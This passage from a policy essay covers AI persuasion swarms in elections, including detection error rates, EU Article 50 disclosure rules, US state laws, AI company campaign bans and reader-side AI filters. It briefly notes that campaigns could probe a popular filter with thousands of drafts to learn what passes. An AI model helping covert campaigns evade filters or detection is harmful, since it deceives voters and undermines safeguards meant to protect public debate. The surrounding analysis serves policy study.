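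Real supporters also post in bursts, so detectors are likely to flag some of them by mistake. Suppose that swarms control 1% of a million accounts, and that a detector catches 90% of those accounts but wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real people, so a platform that removed every flagged account would silence more people than agents. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

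Platforms may not look very hard for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose changing the incentives by denying revenue to content that AI swarms spread, publishing audited figures on bot traffic, and disrupting the market where private firms sell manipulation cheaply.

### Disclosure laws

The European Union has required disclosure under Article 50 of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties that matter most for advocacy agents:

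- Companies that provide conversational AI must design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters such as politics must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it.
- Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. Those with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply.

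Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. An agent that chats with voters by text seems to fall under the first duty. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's guidelines also mention bots on social networks.

The labelling exemption for reviewed text might slow some campaigns down, because a spelling check doesn't count as a review. A campaign publishing a million AI-written posts without labels would need nearly 17,000 staff hours to review each for even one minute. It could avoid this work by labelling them.

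The Act exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a volunteer who posts AI-written arguments from his own account doesn't have to label them. Operators of covert campaigns will probably ignore the rules. Article 50 doesn't require an agent to reveal who is paying for it, though a separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, requires paid political adverts to name their sponsors. National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50. After four months, it is too early to judge how well campaigns comply.

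The US has no federal rule, and its requirements are narrower and differ by state. Besides the limited laws in California and North Dakota, Utah requires political adverts to disclose AI, according to Deseret News. Javaid reported in July that New Jersey might soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters information about elections. A 2025 Texas bill would have required disclosure in political adverts that use AI or substantially alter real images, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but it did not become law.

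A side that voluntarily discloses its use of AI may put itself at a disadvantage. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable AI disclaimers but trusted them significantly less. A disclosure rule that binds both sides removes this disadvantage if both obey it. Disclosure won't reduce crowding, and it won't stop AI from persuading people, since participants in the *Nature* trials knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views.

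### Company bans on campaign use

AI companies can refuse political customers even where the law doesn't require it. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic narrowed its restrictions in September 2025 to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for campaigns.

Companies can't rely on their models to enforce such bans, because the models Chen and colleagues tested almost never refused to persuade. A company therefore has to find out who its customers are and what they are doing.

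A banned campaign can also switch to an open model and run it unobserved on its own computers. A ban therefore mainly restricts campaigns that obey it, and it lets a few companies decide who can use the most persuasive systems.

### Agents that filter for the reader

Readers can also have agents of their own. Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", tools that would label swarm content and let people hide suspect posts or move them down the feed. A shield could score posts on the reader's own device to protect their privacy.

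In the Tullock contest, a filter works much like a higher price per message. If each side pays one cent per message and the filter lets 1% through, each message that reaches a reader costs $1. The two sides still spend $250,000 each and send 50 million messages between them, but only 500,000 get through. The filter reduces congestion for the reader but doesn't save the campaigns any money.

Getting past the filter then becomes part of the contest. If one side learns to get 2% of its messages through while its rival still gets 1%, it pays 50 cents for each message that arrives and wins two-thirds of the time, which gives its rival a reason to improve too. Loder and colleagues report that spammers adapted to some filter changes within two hours, and that senders can use a filter to learn what it accepts. An advocacy agent with access to a popular filter could test thousands of drafts before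 sending one.

A filter that weighs arguments gives campaigns a reason to write for machines, because even the capable AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment tended to favour the more skilled advocate. Weaker judges were less reliable, so people who can afford only a cheap filter may get worse protection.

Even a filter that never makes a mistake has a drawback, according to Loder and colleagues, because it blocks messages that are slightly annoying to the recipient but very valuable to the sender, such as a neighbour's request for help with a petition. Senders also learn nothing from a filter about what a recipient would like to hear. If a voter has her filter hide one party's messages, she will also miss that party's corrections of the other's false claims, and the optimistic view depends on voters seeing those corrections.

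### Free speech, anonymity and small groups

Cheap AI gives some people their first realistic chance to compete. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) quotes a prediction that a candidate who uses AI well can make an advert as good as one from a rival with $50 million. A flat charge per message would be hardest on candidates with little money. A residents' group with $500 could send 50,000 messages at one cent each, but only 5,000 at ten cents.

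A free allowance would protect small groups, and charging some senders less has a precedent. Anderson and de Palma note that the US Postal Service gave non-profit organisations a lower rate for bulk mail. But a large campaign could pose as thousands of small senders and claim an allowance for each, so the authorities would have to check identities.

Identity checks could silence people who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real-name rules endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. An employee who knows that her company falsified its safety data may not tell a regulator if she has to prove who she is. A system that verified users but let them post anonymously would help only if she trusted it to keep her name secret.

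Limits on political messages also restrict speech. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech, so a tax or cap on it would probably face a challenge in court. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms, or use their own counter-messaging agents to suppress dissent. Opt-outs, bonds and personal filters leave the decision to each reader, but they protect only that reader's inbox or feed. They can't protect a comment docket, because officials have a duty to consider the substance of what people send.
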